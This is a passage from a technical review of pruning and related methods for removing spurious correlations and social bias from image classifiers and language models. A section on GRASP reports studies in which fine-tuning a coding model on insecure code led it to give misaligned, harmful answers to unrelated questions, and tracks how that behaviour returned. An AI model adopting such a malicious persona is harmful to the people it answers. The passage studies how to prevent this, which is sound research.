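Here $\delta$ is the prediction minus the label, so $\mathbb{E}[\delta s]$ measures how well the spurious feature predicts the remaining error. The model uses the core features through $Pw$, the part of the second layer that survives the projection, so the removal has to leave $Pw$ in place. If $s$ is independent of the core features, $\mathbb{E}[\delta s]$ equals $-\beta$ just after the removal, where $\beta$ is the weight on $s$ in the best linear predictor for the training data.

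The right-hand side doesn't contain $W_s$, so the shortcut can grow back even if pruning left no trace of it. It starts to return at the first training step. Removing it more thoroughly hardly slows this, and the fine-tuning data matter much more. If those data break the correlation, $\beta$ is zero and there is no shortcut to relearn. If they are biased, the reweighted loss is a way to counter the correlation, at least until the network has memorised the rare conflicting samples.

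The spurious feature also returns in a different place, along $Pw$, the direction that the second layer already uses for the core features. Removing it from there would therefore remove some of the core features too.

### Fast and slow relearning

The model can recover the lost accuracy in another way if the spurious feature correlates with the core features. It can put more weight on those core features, which partly stand in for the missing one. Call this correlation $c$; it isn't the bias ratio. Fel and colleagues simplify the problem by using a squared loss and letting both kinds of feature learn at the same constant speed $\mu$. The share of the original reliance on $s$ that has returned by time $t$ is then

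$$R(t) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(e^{-\mu(1+c)t} + e^{-\mu(1-c)t}\right).$$

About half of the reliance returns quickly, as the first exponential decays. The rest returns with the second exponential, which is 39 times slower at $c = 0.95$. In the fast phase, the model relies on both the spurious feature and the core features that resemble it, and in the slow phase it shifts weight from the core features back to the spurious one.

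The best time to stop is between the phases, when the weight on the core features peaks. The table gives the formulas' values at that point. Removal increases the loss, and "Loss still to recover" is the share of that increase that remains. The last column shows how much reliance on the spurious feature would have returned when the loss fell to the same level if the core features could not substitute for it.

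| Correlation $c$ | Reliance regained | Loss still to recover | Reliance regained at the same loss if $c = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 11.1% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 58% | 6.4% | 75% |
| 0.95 | 53% | 2.1% | 85% |

A short fine-tuning run can thus repair nearly all the damage from the removal while restoring only about half of the model's original reliance on the spurious feature. At $c = 0.95$, reliance takes nearly 17 times as long to reach 90% as to reach the stopping point. But half of the original reliance is still a lot, and all of it returns if the model is trained to convergence. Stopping early also helps little when the spurious and core features are only weakly related.

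These times are hard to convert into passes through a real data set because $\mu$ depends on the network's weights and changes during training. The analysis also assumes that the spurious feature improves the best prediction on the training data. With a squared loss, rebuilding the shortcut would not improve the best fit if the core features predicted the label perfectly. But classifiers are usually trained with losses that keep falling as confidence in the correct label grows. In Park and colleagues' analysis of such a loss, the spurious weights settled above zero even with a perfect core feature.

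A higher learning rate may have two opposing effects. In Fel and colleagues' account, it speeds up the rebuilding of the bias. But Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that networks trained at high rates were more robust to spurious correlations and easier to prune. They argue that the network's confident mistakes on samples that conflict with the bias are an important part of the explanation, so the benefit may depend on having enough of these samples.

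Fel and colleagues also saw a shortcut move in a deep network. They trained DINOv2, a pre-trained image model, on a version of Waterbirds in which all 2,066 training birds stood against the matching background. With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was 51.6%. They then penalised the classifier for responding to changes along a "background direction", which they estimated from 64 birds pictured on both land and water.

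When the penalty stayed on the original direction, worst-group accuracy rose, but the encoder moved the background information to another direction where the penalty had no effect. With the direction recomputed every 100 training steps, the various forms of the penalty reached between 93% and 97.7%. With longer gaps between updates, reliance on the background could grow back before the next update. Updating every 50 steps was frequent enough to counter this, and worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to 95%. The equivalent for a pruned network would be to learn a new mask periodically during fine-tuning, but each new mask could delete additional useful weights.

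### Language models that relearned a pruned concept

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) tested whether models relearn a concept after pruning. They fine-tuned three small language models (DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2) to mark the names of people, places and organisations in text. They then ranked each model's neurons by how differently they responded to place names and to other words, deleted the top half, and retrained the model on the same task.

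The table shows F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, for names of all kinds. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| | Before pruning | After pruning | 2 epochs of retraining | 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons deleted | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons deleted | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons deleted | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

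DistilBERT lost almost all of its ability after pruning, then recovered nearly 98% of the loss within two epochs of retraining. Before pruning, its last layer had the largest share of the neurons most responsive to place names, at 22.1%. After retraining, the last layer's share was 9.0%, and layer 4 had the largest, at 20.1%. In DistilGPT2, the largest share moved from layer 6 to layer 5, while in GPT-2 these neurons were spread more evenly across the layers.

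The neurons that took over had often responded to something similar before. One DistilBERT neuron originally responded most strongly to a mixed group of words that included "Bronze" and "Egyptian". Two epochs after pruning, its top words included "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus". After eight epochs, "Bronze" was back among them, so the neuron responded to both old and new words.

The pruning was too crude to show that one specific concept disappeared and came back. It removed half of all neurons, and DistilBERT's score fell by about as much for names in general as for place names. In DistilGPT2, deleting random neurons did more damage than deleting the supposed place-name neurons. The measure of where the concept reappeared also ranks neurons against one another, so some will always rank highest, however weakly the model represents place names. The experiment does clearly show that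 surviving neurons can quickly take over a lost function when the training data require it.

The task required the network to relearn the removed feature here, because place names can't be labelled without recognising them. Relearning a shortcut is different. A network can recognise digits without using colour, so colour returns only because it lowers the training loss.

Later experiments have found relearning in that case too. Fel and colleagues found it on Waterbirds, and Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) found it in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a coding model with 32 billion parameters on programs containing hidden security flaws. Such training can also make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues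 treat this as a spurious correlation because every training example pairs the task of writing insecure code with the voice of a malicious programmer.

In one comparison, they computed a direction from answers labelled as misaligned or aligned, then blocked weight changes along it. After one epoch, 1.0% of answers to general questions were misaligned, rising to 9.8% after two, compared with 59.1% under ordinary fine-tuning. When they left out incoherent answers, the figures were 0.6%, 3.3% and 4.0%, so by that count the behaviour had almost fully returned after two epochs. They attribute this to the model finding new directions for the same persona. The pattern would be similar if the blocked direction captured only part of the persona and the model took longer to learn the rest.

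The evidence is weaker for pruned image classifiers. Park and colleagues' subnetwork did far worse on Colored MNIST when they retrained its weights with the ordinary loss than with the reweighted one. Relearning the bias may explain much of that gap, but it is impossible to tell without the subnetwork's accuracy before retraining. A direct test would be to fine-tune a debiased subnetwork, such as BISE's, on biased data with an ordinary loss and measure unbiased accuracy after every pass through the data.

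### Does the bias have weights of its own?

Fel and colleagues' linear model starts with the spurious feature in its own direction, which they assume as a stand-in for pre-training. They note that a two-layer linear model trained from small starting weights would instead represent everything along a single direction. Removing the spurious feature from that representation would also remove the core features. Whether pruning can work, and how much harm a second round would do, depends on which of these two models a real network more closely resembles.

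Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, looked for the layers responsible. They divided each of four image architectures into six blocks and trained them on clean and skewed versions of the same data, with some blocks learning from the clean version and the others from the skewed one. The skewed networks make more errors on clean test images, and two measures assign this extra error to blocks:

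- **Encoding** is the share of the extra error that disappears when the block learns from clean data and all the others learn from skewed data.
- **Forgetting** is the share that appears when the block learns from skewed data and all the others learn from clean data.

In one data set, a handwritten digit blended strongly into the corner of each CIFAR-10 image revealed the class in at least 127 of every 128 training images. ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, had an error rate of 4.3% after clean training and 25.3% after skewed training. Giving only its fifth block clean data cut the error by about 14 points (an encoding share of 66.0%), while giving only that block skewed data added only about one point (a forgetting share of 5.1%).

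No single block explained the shortcut in any of the four architectures on this data set. The highest encoding share was 76.4%, and the highest forgetting share was 10.0%. In one network, the encoding shares added up to about 150%, because a shortcut that depends on several blocks weakens when any one of them is clean.

Tsoy and Konstantinov then added blocks one at a time, starting from the input. The networks encoded the corner digit mostly in the first four blocks, but in CelebA between 59% and 65% of the encoding of gender happened in the fifth. The dataset explained 45.7% of the variation in where encoding happened, and the architecture explained 26.3%. Between 67% and 88% of forgetting happened in the final layer, which fits the success of last-layer retraining.

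These results count against pruning one chosen layer, but not against pruning in general. A bias can be spread over many layers and still use different weights from the task in each one. FFW and BISE search the whole encoder, so they don't need the bias to be in one place. The spread also helps explain relearning, since a network can rebuild a shortcut in several places.

### Filters that respond to both features

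A more direct threat to pruning is that the same weights may serve both the core and the spurious feature. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured this kind of entanglement with images that join a CIFAR-10 picture, which determines the label, to a handwritten digit that merely correlates with it. They replace the picture with one from another image and record how much the network's output changes, $E_{\text{core}}$. Doing the same with the digit gives $E_{\text{spurious}}$. Their Core Effect Percentage is the average of

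$$\frac{E_{\text{core}}}{E_{\text{core}} + E_{\text{spurious}}} \times 100\%.$$

A value near 100% means the output depends almost entirely on the picture, and a value near 50% means it depends on both parts about equally. The same measure also works for a single filter inside the network.

In a normally trained network, most filters in the last convolutional layer scored around 50%, but at individual positions in the image the same filters usually scored close to 0% or 100%. A filter uses the same weights at every position, so the same weights responded to the digit in one place and the picture in another. The network then averaged each filter's responses over the whole image, which mixed the two.

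Chew and Wang replaced this averaging with a small attention module, Deep Attention Reweighting (DAR), which learns how much each position should count. They trained the module and a new last layer on a small balanced data set and left the convolutional layers unchanged. The scores for the network's final predictions were:

| | Core Effect Percentage |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.9 |
| Last layer retrained | 81.6 |
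| Last layer and last convolutional layer retrained | 85.7 |
| DAR | 95.2 |
| Ordinary training on data without the correlation | 95.6 |

The third row involves retraining more parameters than DAR does, so extra capacity alone doesn't explain DAR's advantage. On six data sets, DAR was 1.2 to 4.0 points more accurate than last-layer retraining on samples that break the correlation. These gains are modest compared with the change in the Core Effect Percentage. On joined pictures and digits, for example, accuracy rose only from 75.6% to 79.0%.

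The filter scores show a problem with structured pruning, because deleting a filter that responds to both the digit and the picture removes some useful information along with the shortcut. DAR avoids this problem by choosing positions instead of filters, but this works only if the two features occupy different parts of the image. On coloured digits, where colour and shape overlap, DAR did no better than last-layer retraining.

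Yet FFW and BISE worked best on coloured digits. The findings are compatible because Chew and Wang examined the filters at the end of the network, whereas a mask can act on earlier layers, where colour and shape may still be separate. The two kinds of method therefore depend on different kinds of separation, so success with one is weak evidence about whether the other will work.

### Neutralising a feature with one weight

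Changing a single weight can counteract a shortcut, which is surprising if shortcuts spread over many layers and share filters with useful features. In *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) edited one last-layer weight per class in trained networks. Worst-group accuracy rose from 75.3% to 93.2% on Waterbirds and from 48.8% to 84.9% on CelebA.

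To find the weight, they copy the network and train a new last layer on the copy to recognise the spurious feature itself, such as a water background. They then score each connection in this layer. The score is high if the connection has large activations and gradients for the feature and if its activations are specific to few classes. The best-scoring connection identifies the weight to change in the original network. If $w$ is the list of last-layer weights for a class and $w_j$ is the chosen one, its full replacement is

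$$w_j' = -\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2 - w_j^2 + 1}{w_j}.$$

This makes the class's new decision boundary perpendicular to the old one. Replacing the weights completely is often too strong, so they use $r\,w_j' + (1-r)\,w_j$ and adjust $r$. The best values of $r$ were 13% on Waterbirds and 65% on CelebA.

The edit is very different from deletion. Suppose $\lVert w\rVert^2 = 1$ and $w_j = 0.1$. The full replacement is −19.9. Even at $r = 13\%$, the new weight is about −2.5, which is 25 times as large as the old one. Its sign is also reversed, so the neuron now counts strongly against the class it used to support.

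A single weight can cancel a bias that many weights carry, as long as one neuron tracks the spurious feature closely and little else. This is probably what makes the method possible. If ten neurons all respond to the background, each with a weight of 0.1, they contribute 1.0 in total. Deleting one weight leaves 0.9, but changing it to −0.9 brings the total to zero, even though the other nine neurons still respond as before. The result is compatible with Tsoy and Konstantinov's finding that shortcuts are distributed, and it doesn't show that the bias was located in one weight.

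The method fails when no neuron is specific enough. In a network trained to separate even from odd digits, Hakemi and colleagues could remove the ability to classify any single digit except 3. They suspect that 3 has no distinctive features because it shares them with 8. The method also requires knowing the spurious feature and having examples labelled with it. They list the method as needing no group annotations, but they choose $r$ by watching the accuracy of each group, which requires group labels on at least some data.

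No training follows the edit, so the shortcut cannot return immediately. But later fine-tuning on biased data could easily undo the edit, because the neurons that carry the background are all still there and only their weights in the last layer would need to change.

### Blocking the shortcut during fine-tuning

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues propose GRASP, a method that stops fine-tuning from adding new reliance on the spurious feature. It finds that feature without labels and doesn't delete anything from the original model.

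GRASP uses LoRA, a technique that freezes the original weight matrices and learns a small correction $\Delta W$ to each. It has three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way, shortcut included.
2. In each correction $\Delta W$, find the strongest single pattern, which consists of a direction $v$ that the correction reads from its input and a direction $u$ that it writes to its output.
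3. Discard the corrections and fine-tune the original model again, this time subtracting from every gradient $g$ the part that follows the pattern:

$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g,\, uv^{\top}\rangle\, uv^{\top}.$$

The strongest pattern could just as well come from the task, so the method relies on three assumptions. First, the spurious feature must push the weights in the same direction on every training example, varying only in strength. Second, the task must be complex enough to spread its push over many directions. Third, the spurious push must be much stronger than the task's average push. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues defend the third assumption by arguing that the pre-trained model can already do much of the task but assigns a low probability to the accompanying persona.

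Under these assumptions, they prove a lower bound on the match between the pattern that GRASP finds and the true spurious one, where 1 is a perfect match. If the spurious push has average strength $A$, and the task's average push has strength $M$ and spreads over $k$ directions, the bound is

$$1 - \frac{2M}{A\sqrt{k}},$$

minus a noise term that shrinks as the data set grows. With a spurious push five times as strong as the task's and a task spread over 25 directions, the match is at least 0.92 before noise. If the two pushes are equally strong and the task has only four directions, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing.

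Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested GRASP on three language-model tasks. The first task's score is the percentage of insecure programs written on request, and the other two tasks' scores are ratings from 0 to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Unwanted effect | Ordinary | GRASP | Task score, ordinary | Task score, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned answers | 59.1% | 0.0% | 93.9 | 92.3 |
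| Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers | 2.5% | 0.6% | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| Right-leaning financial advice | Right-leaning answers on other topics | 47.3% | 39.7% | 0.77 | 0.99 |

The first result is the most relevant to relearning. Misalignment came back in the second epoch when the labelled direction was blocked, but was still 0.0% after three epochs with GRASP. The financial result is weaker than it looks because the model did better on both measures before any fine-tuning than either fine-tuned version did, leaning right in 33.6% of its answers and scoring 1.69 on financial content.

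The proof that GRASP removes the spurious part of future gradients depends on that part keeping the same direction throughout training. Fel and colleagues' analysis gives a reason to doubt that it will, because in their linear model a blocked feature returns along a new direction. In the insecure-code experiment, three epochs of training produced no misalignment, which suggests that the feature didn't return, though longer training might give a different result. Unlike the blocking in the linear model, GRASP also leaves the existing representation intact, so it doesn't cause the sudden loss of accuracy that makes the linear model rebuild the feature.

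The same procedure could in principle work on a pruned image classifier, with a first round of fine-tuning to reveal how the shortcut returns and a second to block it. It would work better for biases that push the weights in a single direction. In a two-class task such as Waterbirds, the background might do roughly that. In Biased MNIST, a red image might strengthen the link from red to one digit and a blue image the link from blue to another. These are different directions, so most of the colour shortcut could still return after the strongest one is blocked.

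## Does the result carry over to language models and new contexts?

Pruning can make language classifiers, like image classifiers, less reliant on a spurious feature. The results are weaker for social bias in generated text. In the main study of racial bias, pruning almost closed the gap when researchers chose the neurons using the same prompt they tested, but removed less than 40% of it when they chose the neurons in other contexts.

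A spurious feature causes a classifier to mislabel samples that break the correlation, so removing it should raise accuracy on those samples. Social bias is a difference in how a model treats or describes groups of people, and often there is no right answer to check its output against. This means a model can appear less biased because its answers have become less coherent.

### Spurious features in language classifiers

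The experiments in *A Win-win Deal* use the pre-trained language model BERT on three tasks with known shortcuts. When BERT decides whether one sentence follows from another, or whether two questions are duplicates, it tends to answer yes if the two share many words. When it checks a claim against evidence, it can often guess the verdict from the claim alone. Each task has a second test set on which the shortcut doesn't help.

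The researchers compared three training regimes:

1. Fine-tune BERT, then prune it.
2. Learn a mask on the fine-tuned model, reset the surviving weights to their pre-trained values, and fine-tune them.
3. Learn a mask over the pre-trained weights and never fine-tune.

They also compared ordinary cross-entropy with a debiasing loss called product of experts. This loss uses a simple linear classifier that sees only the spurious features, such as word overlap. If $p_b$ is its prediction and $p_m$ is BERT's, the loss for the true class $y$ is

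$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \mathrm{softmax}(\log p_m + \log p_b)_y.$$

Suppose the simple classifier gives "follows" a probability of 90% and the other two classes 5% each, while BERT gives all three equal probability. The loss is 0.11 if "follows" is correct and 3.0 if another class is. Learning what the shortcut already predicts would therefore reduce BERT's loss very little. However, the method requires someone to know the shortcut in advance.

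In the first regime, masks learned with the ordinary loss slightly improved results on the sentence and duplicate-question tests that lacked the shortcut, and masks learned with the debiasing loss did better. At up to 70% sparsity, the debiasing masks also kept at least 95% of the full model's performance on ordinary test data. But fine-tuning the full BERT with the debiasing loss helped too, and pruning that model brought no further improvement, so the benefit of pruning here was mainly a smaller model that was about as robust.

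The third regime complicates the claim that the biased model already contained a less biased one. It applied masks to pre-trained weights that had never been trained on the task. With up to half of the weights removed, the masked model performed comparably to a full BERT fine-tuned with the same loss, so much of the learning evidently happened during mask training. Starting from the fine-tuned weights still gave better results overall.

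The fine-tuning loss matters even after a debiased mask search. In the second regime, most subnetworks scored clearly higher on data without the shortcut when the researchers fine-tuned them with the debiasing loss instead of the ordinary one. When the mask search used data without the shortcut, subnetworks of the fine-tuned BERT reached nearly 100% on the sentence test. Resetting these subnetworks' weights and fine-tuning them with the ordinary loss gave nearly 90% at 50% sparsity.

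Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, tested pruning on chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used ten examples from a multiple-choice task to find the neurons that most strongly supported the model's preferred answer. They then tried deleting the top 5% to 40% in each layer and kept the most accurate version. Llama-2-7B-Chat improved from 44.90% to 49.68% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, whereas deleting random neurons generally didn't help. Ali and colleagues attribute the improvement to removing shortcuts specific to other data sets, but it could also come from correcting a simpler bias, such as a preference for one answer option.

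### Racial bias in advice

*Breaking Down Bias* (Ma, Salinas and colleagues, 2025) studied social bias in one chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In the main scenario, a user asks how much to offer a named seller for a product. The names strongly suggest that the seller is Black or white. The researchers tried 30 products and kept the ten with the largest racial gaps, including a car, a piano and a bicycle. They used 64 names and collected 100 answers for each prompt.

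The researchers measured bias as the average offer to sellers with Black-associated names minus the average offer to sellers with white-associated names, divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Before pruning, this averaged −0.59 over the ten products, so the model suggested paying sellers with Black-associated names considerably less. The figure probably overstates the gap for a typical product, because the researchers selected the worst cases.

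They pruned either neurons or attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier words as it processes later ones. A neuron's score is its activation multiplied by its outgoing weights, summed over the prompt. A head's score is the largest attention weight from any later word to the name. After averaging the scores for each group of names, they deleted the set

$$\mathcal{D} = \text{top}_{\,40\%}(\text{Black names}) \setminus \text{top}_{\,35\%}(\text{white names}),$$

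which contains the neurons in the top 40% for Black names but outside the top 35% for white names. For heads, they used the top 40 and the top 5. They set the chosen components to zero and did no fine-tuning.

The three tests differed in how the researchers chose which components to delete. In the first, they chose components separately for each product and tested the deletion on the same prompt. In the second, they deleted only components that appeared in the sets for all nine other products. In the third, they deleted only components that appeared in the sets for nine prompts about services, activities and finance. Topics included the hourly cost of tax preparation, the weekly hours to set aside for pottery, and the share of income to save for childcare.

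| Source of the deleted components | Bias, neurons deleted | Bias, heads deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| Same product | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| Nine other products | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| Services, activities and finance | −0.37 | −0.57 |

Pruning neurons identified in the other contexts removed about 37% of the bias, and pruning attention heads identified there removed almost none. Only three of the nine prompts were about finance, although the abstract describes this as a transfer from financial decisions to commercial transactions.

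Ma and colleagues did not test the pruned models' general ability. They report how often the models answered with a number within the unpruned model's range, which was at least 98% of the time in every case. That rules out obvious breakdowns, but a single range covered all the products, so a suggestion of $200 for a car could still count as normal.

The bias score also has a weakness. It divides the gap in offers by their standard deviation, so it would fall if pruning merely made the offers more variable. A $59 gap gives a score of 0.59 when the standard deviation is $100, but 0.37 when it is $160. The researchers found the same general pattern with a measure that does not divide by the standard deviation, so extra variability is unlikely to explain the whole result.

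### Is the bias specific to a context?

Ma and colleagues conclude that the model represents racial bias partly as a general concept and partly in ways specific to each context. They find no universal "bias neuron". They therefore argue that the law should place some responsibility on the companies that deploy a model for a particular use, because its developer cannot anticipate every context.

A simpler possible explanation is that the set from other contexts reduced bias less because it deleted fewer neurons. It was the smallest of the three sets used for transfer. Each of these contains only components that appear in nine separate sets, and sets from dissimilar prompts have less in common. Deleting equal numbers of neurons in each test would distinguish between the two explanations.

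Ma and colleagues acknowledge that overfitting is another possibility. In the first test, they chose and tested the neurons on the same prompt. When they instead chose the neurons using prompts for other products, bias moved from +0.07 to −0.20, although the prompts differed only in the product. This change accounts for about three fifths of the deterioration between the first test and the last. Racial bias in offers for a bicycle is unlikely to be a different concept from racial bias in offers for a piano.

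The selection rule adds to the uncertainty. Even if the rankings for Black and white names were identical, the rule would delete the 5% of neurons ranked between the top 35% and the top 40%, and 35 of the top 40 attention heads. Many deleted components may therefore have little to do with race. Between 12% and 16% of the neurons chosen for prompts in other contexts were also chosen for a given product. Since every set contains at least 5% of the neurons, unrelated sets would overlap by at least 5% on average. The researchers did not compare their results with the effect of deleting the same number of random neurons.

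### Do the scores identify biased components?

In *Fairness Pruning*, Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026) compared pairs of prompts that differed in a single demographic word. They scored each neuron by the absolute difference in its average activation between the two prompts. After they deleted up to 40 neurons from Llama-3.2-1B, the model kept 99.49% of its performance on reasoning and general knowledge. However, bias sometimes rose and sometimes fell, because the score had selected both neurons that promoted a stereotype and neurons that opposed it.

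Martra and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on BERT by Voria and colleagues, who selected neurons that pushed towards a particular stereotyped completion. Deleting those neurons consistently reduced the model's confidence in the stereotype. The scores in *Breaking Down Bias* do not measure which way a neuron pushes the output. A neuron that is more active for Black names might raise the suggested offer, and deleting it would then increase the bias.

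Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, tested DiffHeads on two chat models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models answer questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, and choosing either group counts as unfair. DiffHeads deletes attention heads that score highly on unfair answers but not on fair ones. In three of four tests, deleting these heads raised the rate of unfair answers by 1 to 11 percentage points. In the fourth, the rate appeared to fall by 12.7 points, but Alam excluded that result because 31% of the answers could not be classified.

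The style of the prompt, such as a request for a short answer or for step-by-step reasoning, explained 64% of the variation in the head scores. Deleting random heads also had large and inconsistent effects, so a single random deletion is a weak baseline. The unpruned Qwen model gave unfair answers 76.2% of the time, and deleting random heads from the same layers produced rates between 64.1% and 100%.

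The audit used 60 questions to select heads, compared with 2,516 in the original work, so it may have missed an effect that appears at full scale. It also examined a different score from those in *Breaking Down Bias*. Still, if the prompt's wording strongly affects which components score highly, selections made on one prompt could transfer poorly to others even when the underlying bias is the same.

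### Gender bias and language quality

In *Gender Biases and Where to Find Them*, Joniak and Aizawa (2022) tried to locate gender bias in BERT with movement pruning. Movement pruning normally deletes weights that move towards zero during training, but they froze the weights and trained only the mask scores, which determine which weights to keep. They trained these scores to make the representations of gendered words, such as "man" and "woman", perpendicular to those of stereotyped words, such as "doctor" and "nurse", while keeping the representations close to the original ones.

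The researchers deleted either whole heads or small blocks of weights within them. The table shows some of their results. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a stereotyped sentence; the ideal is 50. The GLUE score is an average over language-understanding tasks.

| | Stereotype score | GLUE | Entire heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 62.8 | 79.3 | – |
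| Small blocks pruned | 49.5 | 64.9 | 0 |
| Entire heads pruned | 57.2 | 74.3 | 61 |
| Weights of intermediate layers debiased, no pruning | 53.5 | 74.7 | – |

Block pruning brought the stereotype score close to its ideal of 50, but it also cut the score on a test of whether sentences are grammatical from 58.6 to 2.7. A model that chose between sentences at random would also have a stereotype score of 50, so some of the apparent improvement may be due to lost ability.

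No head disappeared entirely in that run, and Joniak and Aizawa suggest that gender bias may be spread over many heads. Pruning affected the intermediate layers most, so they tried debiasing those layers' weights directly. This gave a better stereotype score than pruning entire heads, with about the same language ability (last row), so pruning was more useful here for finding which layers to debias than for removing the bias.

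In *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers*, Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023) prompted six language models with sentences about different groups and used a classifier to rate the toxicity of the continuations. They measured bias by adding up how far each group's toxicity was from the average. If two groups had ratings of 0.6 and 0.8, the average would be 0.7 and the bias would be 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

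They removed each head one at a time and measured the change in bias and in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Their method keeps the heads that matter most for perplexity, about 30% of heads in five of the six models, then prunes the remaining heads that contribute most to bias. It does no fine-tuning afterwards. The reduction in gender bias ranged from 8% for Llama 2 to 39.5% for one of the GPT-Neo models, and perplexity rose only slightly. Choosing heads by bias alone usually reduced bias further but often raised perplexity to unacceptable levels.

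This method is less prone to the problem of direction, because it measures how deleting a head changes the bias. But the toxicity measure has its own ambiguity. If pruning halved the toxicity for both groups in the example, to 0.3 and 0.4, the bias would also halve, but toxicity would still be a third higher for the second group than for the first.

Pruning to reduce gender bias also reduced bias based on race, nationality and sexual orientation in the three small models that Zayed and colleagues examined. Religious bias fell in two of them and rose slightly in the third. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) reports a related kind of transfer from strengthening neurons instead of deleting them. Strengthening neurons found with three questions about race and problem-solving also reduced other racial stereotypes.

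These findings are compatible with the weak transfer in *Breaking Down Bias*, because Zayed and colleagues tested transfer between social groups on the same kind of task, while Ma and colleagues kept the groups and changed the situation. A head that makes continuations more toxic could do so for many groups without affecting the price the model gives for a bicycle.

### Limiting bias during compression

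Some researchers have a more modest aim, which is to stop pruning for size from adding bias. Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues (2026), in *Debias-SparseGPT*, modified SparseGPT, a compression method that deletes weights and adjusts the others so that each layer's output changes as little as possible. They use pairs of sentences that differ only in the group mentioned. If $X_0$ and $X_1$ are a layer's inputs for the two sentences, $W$ its original weights and $\hat W$ its pruned weights, the method minimises

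$$\tfrac12\lVert (W-\hat W)X_0\rVert^2 + \tfrac12\lVert (W-\hat W)X_1\rVert^2 + \lVert (W-\hat W)(X_0-X_1)\rVert^2.$$

The first two terms preserve the layer's output for each sentence, and the third preserves the difference between the two outputs. If the original outputs differ by 10, the third term penalizes a change to 8 as much as a change to 12. The objective therefore favors keeping whatever bias the original model had over reducing it.

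Proskurina and colleagues tested nine models on questions that do not give enough information to choose between two people, so the right answer is "not stated". The table shows accuracy on two such benchmarks, UnQover and BBQ, after a quarter of the weights were pruned.

| | UnQover, unpruned | SparseGPT | Debias-SparseGPT | BBQ, unpruned | SparseGPT | Debias-SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
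| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.10 | 35.60 | 60.46 | 76.40 | 67.10 | 70.70 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 73.17 | 70.60 | 74.41 | 86.30 | 85.40 | 86.60 |
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 17.44 | 17.82 | 21.54 | 41.60 | 37.00 | 37.90 |

The new method beat SparseGPT on UnQover for all nine models, with similar perplexity and general knowledge. On BBQ, it did better for five models and worse for four. Llama's UnQover score doubled after pruning, which is not explained by the method's objective of preserving the original outputs. Proskurina and colleagues suggest that Llama changed so much because it was unsure of its answers before pruning. On BBQ, the pruned Llama was still worse than the original.

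The advantage is less reliable when pruning removes half the weights. With two of every four weights removed, Qwen's UnQover accuracy fell to 28.45% with SparseGPT and 24.94% with the new method. Adding 256 ordinary dialogues to the text that guides the pruning raised these scores to 42.46% and 47.26%.

In that setting, the researchers also restricted the sentence pairs to one kind of bias at a time. Pairs about religion gave 53.03% accuracy on questions about race, while pairs about race gave 38.61%. Religion pairs also worked best for questions about nationality and gender, so matching the pairs to the targeted bias mattered less than some other property of the text. Even with religion pairs, average accuracy was 52.50%, about 21 points below the unpruned model's.

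## Does pruning for size make bias worse?

Pruning a network to make it smaller often reduces accuracy much more for some classes or groups than for others, and it can also make a language model rely more on a shortcut. Nahon and colleagues cite *Simon Says* (Blakeney, Huish and colleagues, 2021) for arguments against debiasing by pruning, but its experiments are about the harm caused by compression. None of them targets a bias attribute when pruning, so they do not directly contradict the results of FFW, BISE or DCWP.

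### What *Simon Says* measured

Blakeney and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 equally common classes. During training they removed whole filters, taking the same share from every layer, until 30%, 45%, 60% or 75% were gone. Pruning ended halfway through training, and the remaining filters trained for another 120 epochs.

Overall accuracy can hide a large loss in one class, so they compare the pruned and unpruned networks class by class. For class $i$, $\delta_i^{\mathrm{FN}}$ is the percentage change in the share of its images that the network misses. $\delta_i^{\mathrm{FP}}$ is the percentage change in the share of other images that the network wrongly assigns to the class. Combined Error Variance (CEV) measures how widely these pairs of changes scatter around their average $\bar\delta$, and Symmetric Distance Error (SDE) measures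 how far the two changes differ within each class:

$$\mathrm{CEV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert \delta_i - \bar\delta \rVert^2, \qquad \mathrm{SDE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{|\delta_i^{\mathrm{FN}} - \delta_i^{\mathrm{FP}}|}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Suppose a network sorts 300 test images, 100 from each of three classes. For each class, the table lists how many of its images the network misses, then how many images from other classes the network wrongly assigns to it.

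| | Unpruned | Pruned, even damage | Pruned, uneven damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 20, 20 | 22, 22 | 14, 26 |
| Bicycle | 20, 20 | 22, 22 | 14, 26 |
| Shrew | 20, 20 | 22, 22 | 38, 14 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 78% | 78% |
| CEV | – | 0 | 4,000 |
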